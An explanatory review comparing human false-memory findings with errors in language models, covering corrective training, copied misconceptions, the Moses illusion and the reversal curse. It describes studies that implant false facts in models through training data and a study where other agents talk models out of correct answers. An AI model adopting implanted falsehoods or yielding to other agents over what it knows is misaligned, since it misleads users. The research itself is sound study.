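In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups recalled the text about equally well, but the first group referred to the paint and gas more often when explaining the fire. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations. Psychologists call this reliance on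 corrected information the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert found that correcting the claim immediately worked no better than correcting it later. The claim's role in the story mattered more. People kept using the discredited information when it helped explain the fire, but not when the text mentioned it only incidentally. Offering another cause reduced its influence more than simply denying the first one did. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people still use discredited information even when they remember the correction well.

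Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, found the effect again in 44 French speakers. They also describe an earlier experiment in which both groups referred to the paint and gas equally often, although the control group was told that a closet "reportedly containing" these materials had been empty. Either the correction had worked completely, or mentioning the paint and gas was enough to influence both groups.

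### The hypercorrection effect

In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that confident errors were the easiest to correct, which psychologists now call the hypercorrection effect. They had expected these errors to be the hardest to correct, because a strongly associated wrong answer should interfere more with the right one.

In a later experiment described by Duke Today (2012), students answered 120 science questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. Students who took the test again six minutes later corrected 86% of their errors, and were more likely to correct the confident ones. This tendency was still present after a week, but *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports that some confident errors came back. Brain recordings from young and older adults in *On Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* support one explanation,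 that people pay more attention to corrections that surprise them.

### Predictions for corrective training

If a model learns a falsehood and then trains on the truth, the continued influence effect predicts that it will answer direct questions correctly but still use the falsehood in tasks that depend on the fact. Its mistakes should follow from the falsehood, as when people blame stored paint for a fire even after being told there was no paint. These mistakes should be more common for claims that explain something than for isolated facts.

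The hypercorrection effect predicts that the same amount of corrective training will fix more of a model's confident errors than its hesitant ones. Next-token training responds to something like surprise, because it changes the model more when the right answer had a low probability. But correcting a confident error also requires a larger change in the model's probabilities.

In a simple case with two possible answers, let *p* be the probability of the right one. Training on the right answer raises its log odds at a rate proportional to 1 − *p*. If *z* is the starting log odds, the training needed to reach even odds is proportional to

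−z + 1 − e^z

If *p* starts at 0.05, *z* is −2.94 and the result is 3.9. If *p* starts at 0.4, *z* is −0.41 and the result is 0.74. The confident error therefore takes about five times as much training to correct. This calculation assumes that training can adjust the two answers in isolation, but it suggests models should show the opposite of hypercorrection.

### False capitals in questions and in a game

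In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false fact affects decisions as much as direct answers. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each targeted country. They trained matching models on the same text with the true capitals.

The models then played a game that never appeared in training. Each board has eight cities, including a country's true and false capitals. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the choice depends only on the model's answers.

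| Model | False answers to direct questions | False choices in the game, after true → false training | Game accuracy, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | **6.9% → 21.3%** | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
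| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | **88.1% → 61.7%** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the rule that picks the city, because only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false capital usually needs three of those four answers to win. In the smallest model, 42.4% of the answers to these four questions favored the false capital after false training, compared with about 28% after true training. If the answers were independent, the false capital would get at least three of them in 21% of games after false training and 7% after true training, which almost exactly matches the rates in the table.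 The result to explain is therefore the drop from 100% on direct questions to 42% on a single yes-or-no question.

False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can pick a third city.

Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, the false statements could still affect its decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Its preference for the true capital had nearly disappeared, with the average advantage in log probability per token falling from 18.4 to 0.15.

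Another test shows that a false capital can affect later reasoning when a model has to name the capital first. Asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, one model answered "Chilean peso". When it had to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions of this kind, the models gave an answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't. When they didn't name the capital, they may have recalled the country's currency without using the capital.

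### Training on the truth afterwards

The false statements still affected answers after training on them stopped. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on geography text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In one experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the affected countries. After corrective training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But its game accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models trained only on the true capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

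This resembles continued influence but differs in the details. The falsely trained models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction. Afterwards, only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% where it was wrong, so their answers carried almost no information. People in the warehouse experiment reason sensibly from a false premise, whereas these models had apparently lost the ability to answer this type of question. It is unclear why this happened only after false training.

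A second experiment, which kept the true statements alongside the false ones, more strongly suggests that some trace of a falsehood survives correction. Correction restored the direct answers, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. But the corrected models preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than models without false training. When told to use the false capital, they chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the other models. The surviving trace did not consistently make the corrected models' decisions worse.

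The main correction result comes from one small model trained three times. Llama models became worse at the game after corrective training, even if they had never trained on the false capitals. Capitals are also isolated facts, and Johnson and Seifert's results suggest that isolated facts should have little continued influence.

Retracted research is a closer parallel. A *Negation Neglect* co-author described rough early tests in which models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but correctly identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. However, the training text may have included copies of the paper from before the retraction.

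Mayne and colleagues also found that models accepted the false claims 88.6% of the time on average after training on documents with warnings, but only 39.9% when the documents also gave the true version of events. This resembles the benefit of giving people another cause for the fire. But sentences that directly denied the claim, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced acceptance to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested, without offering an alternative. These corrections also appeared together with the claims, not in later training.

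### How deeply models hold implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues found that false facts can affect indirect tasks much more than they did in the capitals game. They judged how deeply a model held a claim by whether it used the claim in other tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. Models trained on a false temperature for baking cakes used it even when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling models they had just been trained on something false had little effect, and so did longer reasoning.

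The variety of the training text may explain much of the difference. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied but kept their number the same, the models' answers to direct questions changed little, but they used the false fact much more in indirect tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's main experiments with Qwen2.5 models used only five sentence patterns for the capitals. Their models may have learned to complete those sentences without connecting the false capital to much else. If so, corrective training on equally narrow text could restore the correct answer to direct questions without repairing anything else.

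Models treated some implanted claims less consistently. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. This is quite close to continued influence, although the model had received no corrective training.

Tests of the models' internal activity gave similarly mixed results. Simple classifiers labeled most implanted claims as true, except the most blatantly false ones. A stricter method could still distinguish most implanted claims from real facts, but not the most plausible ones. The difference it detected could come from the style of the invented documents rather than from disbelief.

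Methods that edit a fact directly in a model's weights seem to leave the original fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that switching off a small set of weights recovered original facts, including ones not used to find that set. This supports the idea that the old and new answers compete, at least for these methods.

### The bushfire posts

In a second study, Tian and Rizoiu used misinformation that had circulated on Facebook about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action over the fires, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

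The researchers trained a small Qwen model on either the misleading posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text. They repeated this three times and asked each model 12 questions. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. The corrected posts replaced the misleading ones, so this experiment does not show what remains when a correction comes later.

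The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts caused the false claim. Passages mentioning arson arrests led to the claim in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Passages about charges never led to it with either number. The models could therefore learn the false claim from passages that didn't contain the false number.

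The models also gave the number 183 less often as training went on, in 22 of 48 answers at an early checkpoint and 3 of 48 at the end. But their answers were still far too high. The researchers checked each answer against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure, and wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96.

Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, in which people lose exact details before they lose the gist. The outcome is similar, but there are simpler explanations. An exact number is arbitrary and easy to confuse with others, while "arrested for arson" is a common phrase that fits any story about suspicious fires. Most of the early answers of 183 became 133, which models trained on neutral text also often gave. Wrong results rose in those models too, from 55 to 68 of 96, so the model's own tendencies partly explain why the impression of a large number remained.

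To match the human pattern more closely, an experiment would need to track the story and the number from the same point in training and show that the number fades faster. It would also need to control for how predictable each was from other text.

### Whether confident errors are harder to train away

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that a model's confident beliefs are harder to change. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. Less plausible claims also needed more documents. These experiments replaced true beliefs with false ones, but confident false beliefs should also be harder to correct if training works the same way on true and false claims.

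Corrections in the prompt can fail for a similar reason. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) calls facts that resist such corrections "stubborn knowledge". In one example, the new answer, "English", became much more probable but remained slightly less probable than the old one, "French".

Some evidence conflicts with this. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that replacing a fact a model already knew was slightly harder than adding a new one, but that correcting an existing error generally went better. However, it did not compare confident errors with hesitant ones.

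Corrected errors also do not always return in models the way they do in people. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that when later training erased an edit, the model often gave a more common alternative instead of its original answer. One model had originally answered "Paris", and an edit changed this to "Philadelphia". After further training, it answered "London".

Training with rewards can even make some wrong answers more probable. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, studied models learning to solve mathematics problems. The standard method penalizes all wrong solutions to a problem about equally, and some of them became more probable as training went on. The researchers measured this change as

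c = log(probability now / probability before this training)

They then multiplied the usual penalty by 1 + log(1 + e^c). A wrong solution with a *c* of 2 receives about three times the usual penalty, while one with a *c* of −3 receives hardly any extra. This raised the chance that one model would find a right answer in 32 attempts from 91.3% to 94.3%. The result suggests that confident errors need stronger correction, at least in mathematics, although a positive *c* means only that an error has become more probable, and its probability may still be low.

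Confident errors also remain after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In *The Alignment Paradox*, base models made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of 22,267 factual questions, and this training multiplied those errors. They were most common for subjects of low to middling popularity, which is some evidence for the peak that the familiarity account predicts.

None of these experiments compares how many confident and hesitant factual errors remain after the same amount of corrective training. The evidence so far makes it seem likely that models lack the hypercorrection effect, but this will remain unclear until someone makes that comparison.

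## Errors copied from people

A model that makes the same mistake as people may have copied it from them, which is a simpler explanation than a similar weakness of memory. People write down what they misremember, and models train on that text. If enough websites misquote a line from a film, a model can learn the misquotation the same way it learns the capital of France, without any process that resembles human memory.

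### Three routes to a shared error

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may have copied the error from people who made it in the training text. It may have picked it up from a user or another model that had just suggested Sydney in conversation. Or it may have made the error independently, because Sydney is often mentioned with Australia, even though no training text called it the capital.

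Only an error the model did not copy resembles the word-list experiment, in which people recall *sleep* although it wasn't on the list. Copying is less of a problem for the predictions about repetition, because they concern false statements that are in the training text. It is a serious problem for the predictions about association, because a strong association also leads people to write the false statement, so the training text often contains both the association and the statement.

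Bayes' rule shows how much a shared error should count as evidence:

odds of a similar process after the error = odds before × P(error | similar process) / P(error | copying alone)

If a false answer is common in the training text, a model might give it 90% of the time if it has a humanlike process and 85% of the time if it only copies. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw the model give that answer, should raise their probability of a humanlike process from 50% to about 51%. If the false answer appears nowhere in the text, the figures might be 40% and 2%, and the same person should raise that probability to about 95%.

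### The Mandela effect

Fiona Broome, a self-described paranormal researcher, found that many people shared her false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. He died in 2013. The term "Mandela effect" now covers any specific false memory that many people share, such as remembering the Monopoly Man with a monocle.

Prasad and Bainbridge (2022), in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, showed 100 adults three versions each of 40 well-known characters and logos and asked them to pick the real one. For seven of the 40, people picked one particular false version more often than the real one. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* describes a 2024 repeat with 389 people, which found the same effect for those seven and for the cat from *Tom and Jerry*. The report also corrected a statistical error in the original study, which left the original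 result for Waldo, from the *Where's Waldo?* books, just short of significance.

Prasad and Bainbridge also collected images of the seven icons from Google to see how often people see the false versions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was* reports the results. The table compares these results with people's choices in the 2024 repeat, calculated from its published test statistics.

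| Icon | People who chose the false version | People who chose the real version | Online images showing the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| Curious George | **70%** | 28% | **0%** |
| Volkswagen logo | 65% | 29% | 18% |
| Waldo | 58% | 33% | 28% |
| Fruit of the Loom logo | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Monopoly Man | 54% | 43% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 53% | 25% | Under 5% |

People chose the false Curious George as often as the false C-3PO, although none of the collected images showed the false Curious George. In another experiment, people looked at the real image and, minutes later, still often chose the false one. They didn't seem to be guessing. According to the paper's figures, as quoted by IFLScience, people attributed 67% of their errors on these icons to remembering the false feature, compared with 45% for similar icons without a Mandela effect.

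Prasad and Bainbridge think the errors have different causes for different icons. People may add a monocle because they associate monocles with rich men of the nineteenth century, which would make it the same kind of error as *sleep*. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers suggest that people rarely see C-3PO's legs, one of which is silver, and assume both are gold like the rest of him. Google results are an imperfect guide to what people saw as children, and some participants may have heard others mention the monocle. Still, the experiments are good evidence that people can share an error without copying it.

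A language model giving the Monopoly Man a monocle would be much weaker evidence, because the monocle is rare in pictures but common in text, where many articles and forum posts discuss the Mandela effect. Most of these say he has no monocle, so a right answer would not show that the model is immune to the error either. A better test would be to train an image generator on real pictures of the Monopoly Man and ordinary pictures of rich men, some with monocles, and then check whether it added one to him.

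### Misquoted lines

People copy many famous misquotations from others rather than forming them as false memories. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gives examples of a model crediting George Washington with "I cannot tell a lie", which comes from Mason Locke Weems, and Plato with a line by George Santayana. Nobody alive heard Washington or Plato speak, so people who make these mistakes have copied them too.

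Many people who have heard Darth Vader say "No, I am your father" remember the line as "Luke, I am your father". *Truth Forest* (2023) reports that Llama 2, asked what Vader says to Luke in *The Empire Strikes Back*, answered "I am your father". This answer leaves out the misremembered "Luke", so it hardly shows the human error. After the researchers altered the model's internal activity, it answered that Vader says nothing to Luke, and they list this among the corrected answers. Scores on such questions can therefore be a poor measure of whether a model shares a human error.

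In the same list, Llama 2 was asked who said "Let them eat cake" and answered that people often attribute the line to Albert Einstein. People usually name Marie Antoinette, so the model probably did not copy this mistake from them. Einstein's name appears with many quotations, so association is a plausible cause, but this is only one answer.

### TruthfulQA and larger models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of copied errors, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans called the expected errors "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that warned against common myths, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

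With the standard prompt, larger models did worse. The smallest GPT-3 model avoided falsehoods 37% of the time and the largest 20%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Copying people's errors would explain this, since larger models reproduce the patterns in their training text more accurately.

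The decline looks less dramatic after accounting for how informative the answers were and how the questions were chosen. Small models often avoided falsehoods by saying nothing useful, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%. The researchers had also filtered just over half of the questions, removing any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. On the unfiltered questions, the decline was smaller, and the largest model did slightly better than the next largest.

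To check whether odd wording had caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China, but correctly answered the United States when asked about chocolate chip cookies. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The errors therefore seem to come from the misconceptions, but this does not prove that the model copied those misconceptions from people. GPT-3 also answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, which could come from an association with witches or from confusing fiction with fact.

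The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even in base models. Evans, Chua and Lin also replaced the old multiple-choice test, after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Models' scores on the old and new versions were closely correlated, so most models were probably not exploiting this flaw.

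*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) found opposite trends among 63 base models. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a reasoning test rose (r = −0.99 across eight models). Among larger models from several families, both scores rose together. The size at which the decline reversed varied from about 0.12 billion weights in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline at any size.

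The last result fits the copying explanation, because selected text probably contains fewer misconceptions, but these model families also differ in other ways. Larger models may also have learned which kinds of text correct a misconception and which repeat it. Neither trend is much evidence of whether models make humanlike errors without copying them from people, because the questions are about misconceptions that people already state in writing.

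### Students' wrong answers

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares language models with students across a wider range of errors. The study used 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options and answers from at least 50 students, to test Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

When a model saw all the options and chose a letter, the probabilities it gave to the wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students who chose them. When it chose wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, versus 33% by chance. The smallest models matched the students nearly as often as the largest.

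The researchers also measured how probable each answer's text was when the model saw only the question. The correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, and the models picked the students' most common wrong answer 39% to 44% of the time. If the models had simply learned the students' errors from text, those errors should be probable even when the other options aren't shown. These results are some evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation, though an answer's wording also affects its probability.

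Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter gives a better match because students also compare the options. But the questions themselves could explain the match. Teachers write some wrong options to catch a particular misconception, and others may be easy to rule out. Anyone with partial knowledge would then tend to make the same choice, whatever process they used. The study did not control for this, or for whether the questions and discussions of them were in the training text.

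### Errors from other agents

Models can also pick up errors in conversation. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) found that many commercial models accepted false details about films when a user pressed them. People come to share false memories this way too. *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants recalled the same false details only after exposure to misinformation.

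Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied what they called the Mandela effect in groups of AI agents. They tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A model first answered alone, then read messages from other agents arguing for a plausible wrong answer. In some groups the agents had roles, such as inventing supporting details or posing as an expert.

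Agents without roles turned between 15% (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 69% (Qwen3-32B) of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. For agents with roles, the range was 31% (GPT-5) to 99% (Llama 3.1 8B). The influence of agents with roles peaked in groups of six and declined in larger groups, perhaps because so much agreement looked suspicious.

These results show that other agents can very easily lead models into error, but the results are a poor match for the human effect. Nobody in Prasad and Bainbridge's experiments argued for the monocle, whereas here the researchers chose the error and had every other agent promote it. Telling GPT-4o to rely on its own knowledge first reduced the share of changed answers from 46% to 18%, so it often still had the right answer available. Xu and colleagues also tested what they call long-term memory, but they did this by putting a summary of the discussion back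 in the prompt, without changing the models' weights.

### Designs that rule out copying

Researchers can show that a model made an error independently only if they know it had no false answer to copy. Invented facts, such as details about a made-up person, help because nobody already has misconceptions about them. But the researchers' own text must not state the false answer, or the model can copy it.

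A controlled corpus, in which researchers choose all the training text, gives the strongest evidence on whether a model copied an error. Researchers can keep every statement true and change only how often things occur together. If a particular false answer then becomes more common, the model cannot have copied it.

Researchers can test existing models for errors that no person has written down. They would predict a wrong answer from associations in the training text, search that text to confirm that it never states the answer, and then ask the model the question. This requires public training text, and the search can miss paraphrases. The standard word lists suit this test poorly because psychologists have published them together with their lures, so a model's training text may say that people falsely recall *sleep*.

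The table applies this standard to the main experiments on models.

| Experiment | Could the model have copied the error? | Rules out copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, random tokens | No. The wrong pairing was never in the text. | **Yes** |
| Wang and colleagues, surnames | No, for people who were not in the text. | **Yes** |
| Tong and colleagues, invented pairs of people | No, but the test measured preferences, not wrong answers. | **Yes** |
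| Zucchet and colleagues, invented biographies | No, for people who were not in the text. | **Yes** |
| Jung and Gonen, invented terms | No. The terms appeared in none of 3.4 billion documents. | **Yes** |
| Nagy and colleagues, word lists | No. The network saw only the listed words. | **Yes** |
| Hu and colleagues, pairs of scientists | Unlikely, since the descriptions were new. | Probably |
| Mayne and colleagues, claims marked as false | It could copy the claim, but the text said it was false. | Partly |
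| Sun and colleagues, errors traced in Olmo | Possibly. Documents with both trigger and error may state the error. | No |
| Churina and colleagues, false answers | Yes, by design. | No |
| Tian and Rizoiu, false capitals | Yes, by design. | No |
| Lin and colleagues, misconceptions | Yes. | No |
| Liu and colleagues, students' errors | Possibly. | No |

Most experiments that pass concern association or missing knowledge. The random-token experiment on knowledge overshadowing is especially clear because no human misconception could have influenced it. The experiments on repeated falsehoods fail by design, but because they control how much false material the models are given, they can still show whether repetition and existing knowledge affect models as they affect people.

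Nagy and colleagues come closest to getting people and a machine to make the same error independently when given the same material, but nobody has yet done the equivalent with a language model's training text.

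## Where the comparison breaks down

The cause of a model's error may have no counterpart in human memory, even when the model did not copy the error from anyone. Models learn from different material than people do, store it differently, and often do further work before answering. Each of these differences makes some predictions from the human experiments fail.

### Lived events and the Moses illusion

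The students who misremembered a road sign had watched the car stop at it, whereas a model that gets the capital of Australia wrong is mistaken about the world rather than its own past. Some human findings therefore have no equivalent in a model's stored knowledge. For example, repeatedly imagining an action makes people more likely to falsely remember performing it, but a model has no memories of performing actions that it could confuse with imagined ones.

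People also make errors about general knowledge, and these are a closer match to language models' errors. In the Moses illusion, one of the best known, people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two," overlooking that it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that in the original experiments, people gave this kind of answer to 52.3% of such questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when people instead judged whether a statement beginning with "Moses" was true. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

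The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people check only parts of a question against what they know and accept a close enough match. Moses is close enough to Noah, but Nixon is not. Alternatively, people might notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a "can't say" option and told them to use it for unanswerable questions. The students still gave the expected wrong answer 49% of the time. Some may not have known the facts, since a separate group got only about 70% of them right. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

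Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested models on 50 new questions of this kind, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. A version of GPT-3 gave the expected wrong answer to 72% of them, although it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Telling it to check for untrue assumptions reduced this to 32%. Because the questions were new, GPT-3 is unlikely to have copied the answers. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that words in the question made related words more probable, which resembles the association account. They also offer an explanation that has nothing to do with memory, which is that people rarely reply to a question by challenging it, so the training text contained few examples of doing so.

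The illusion was much weaker in later models, at 16% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The human results would not have predicted such a rapid decline, since neither money nor a "can't say" option helps people much. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cautions that the early failures do not show that those models lacked the ability to check facts, because people fall for the illusion too.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) found in Minerva-7B, a small model trained mostly on Italian and English, an effect similar to that of moving "Moses" to the front of the sentence. The researchers presented 25 falsehoods in five ways. The model accepted 18 of them when the prompt was a question about something else that took the falsehood for granted, but only one to four when the prompt was a statement of the falsehood followed by a request for the truth. Suppressing the signal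 for the false answer restored the right answer in 11 of 25 cases where the model had answered falsely but the right answer was still detectable in its internal activity. Suppressing a random signal never had this effect, which suggests that the false answer was competing with the true one.

Larger models also accept many false assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Even with reasoning turned on, models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. These failures may not all be Moses illusions, because the models may not have known that some of the claims were false. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for getting models to reject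 false assumptions also consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, often because the models rejected true assumptions that they could not verify.

The Moses illusion is not quite a false memory. Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark does not remember Moses building it, and will usually correct the name when someone points out the error. The illusion supports the comparison for errors about known facts, but it provides little evidence about the lasting false beliefs that training can produce.

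### Time, sleep and retrieval

Human memories keep changing after they form. People lose details over days and weeks, sleep affects what they retain, and recalling an event can change how they recall it the next time. A deployed model's weights stay the same until its developer updates them. If someone asks the same model the same question a month later, in a new conversation with the same settings, each possible answer is as likely as before. The answer may differ, but only because a model's output is usually partly random.

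Predictions about delay and retrieval fail for a deployed model because its weights are fixed. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that false memories will outlast true ones because exact details fade first, but nothing in the model fades. Students who had recalled a word list were also more likely to later recognize its lure, a related word that was not on the list. But a model that generates the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia for one user does not become more likely to generate it for the next.

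The best reply is that further training takes the place of time, but it is not a reliable substitute for forgetting. Models can lose details during further training, as they did with the number in the bushfire posts. But false capitals became more common when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text about other countries. The effect of further training depends on the text used, so an experimenter cannot simply convert a week's delay into a number of training steps.

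### Facts in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not name A when asked about B, a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on the statement that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* might still fail to name her when asked who directed it.

The problem persists in models trained only to predict the next token. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and on some in only one, then tested them on the missing direction. They compared next-token training with two methods that hide words and have the model fill them in, one using a model that reads text in both directions and the other using an ordinary left-to-right model.

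| Training facts | Ordinary training | Hidden words, reads both ways | Hidden words, reads left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | **16.7%** |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Both methods failed completely if the model never had to predict the first item in the fact from the second. Even when they worked, the internal activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, although their tests could have missed a more complicated link.

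Changing the training text also helps. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that showing models facts in both orders largely removed the problem. It attributes the problem to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by adding a special kind of training example. Diffusion language models, which can fill in words in any order, have the problem to a lesser degree, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

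Strong models now have only modest trouble with reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others. The models therefore seem to store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them, much as people can recognize things they cannot recall.

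Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, found the same pattern with parents and children. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion weights a list of possible children for each parent. When they scored each child by how probable the child's name was after the parent's, the top-scoring child was correct 53.6% of the time. When they scored each child by how probable the parent's name was after the child's, the figure was 90.7%. Part of the difference arose because some names are more probable in any context, but correcting for this raised the first figure only to 75.2%. The test used facts for which one of the models could already name the parent when given the child, but the second method's advantage over the corrected first method was about as large for facts chosen without this check.

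After studying a pair of words, people can usually recall either one from the other about equally well, although the word-list experiments showed that human associations also have a direction. Similarly, someone who knows the name of a singer's mother can normally name the mother's daughter. The prediction that knowing a fact will protect against errors about it fails for models, because a model can know the fact in one direction and still give a confident wrong answer in the other. A test of errors about known facts therefore has to check knowledge in the same direction as the question.

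Wording is less of a problem on average. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Kim and colleagues found that rewording can correct many individual errors. Both findings can be true, since a new wording may fix some answers and spoil others.

### Learning from one exposure

A single misleading question changed many students' memory of the road sign, and reading a statement once can make it seem truer. Models usually need far more repetition. In the earlier experiment with invented facts, they needed hundreds of exposures.

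Training only on a small set of facts takes fewer exposures, but still dozens. Seo and Lim also trained models with 600 million weights to name one child for each parent. Judging by the training settings, each of 1,500 pairs appeared about 25 times, after which the models reproduced 80% to 90% of the names exactly. In another experiment, each of 512 pairs appeared about 75 times, and the models reproduced about 97%. The second set was also smaller, so repetition may not explain the whole improvement.

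This comparison is somewhat unfair to models, because a person who hears something once may think about it many times afterwards, and each time could act as another exposure. Models can also use a fact that appears only once in the prompt, but they lose access to it when the conversation ends.

The comparison fails for small numbers of repetitions. In people, the first exposure to a false statement has the largest effect. In a language model, a single false sentence in ordinary training text should have almost no effect, unless the model has already partly learned the claim from other text. This does not affect the broader prediction that more repetition produces more errors.

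### Reasoning, later training and search

Much of the evidence about association comes from models answering directly, but many chatbots now reason or search the web first. If these steps mostly remove errors of association, the human findings could predict errors in a model's direct answers well and still be a poor guide to the errors users see.

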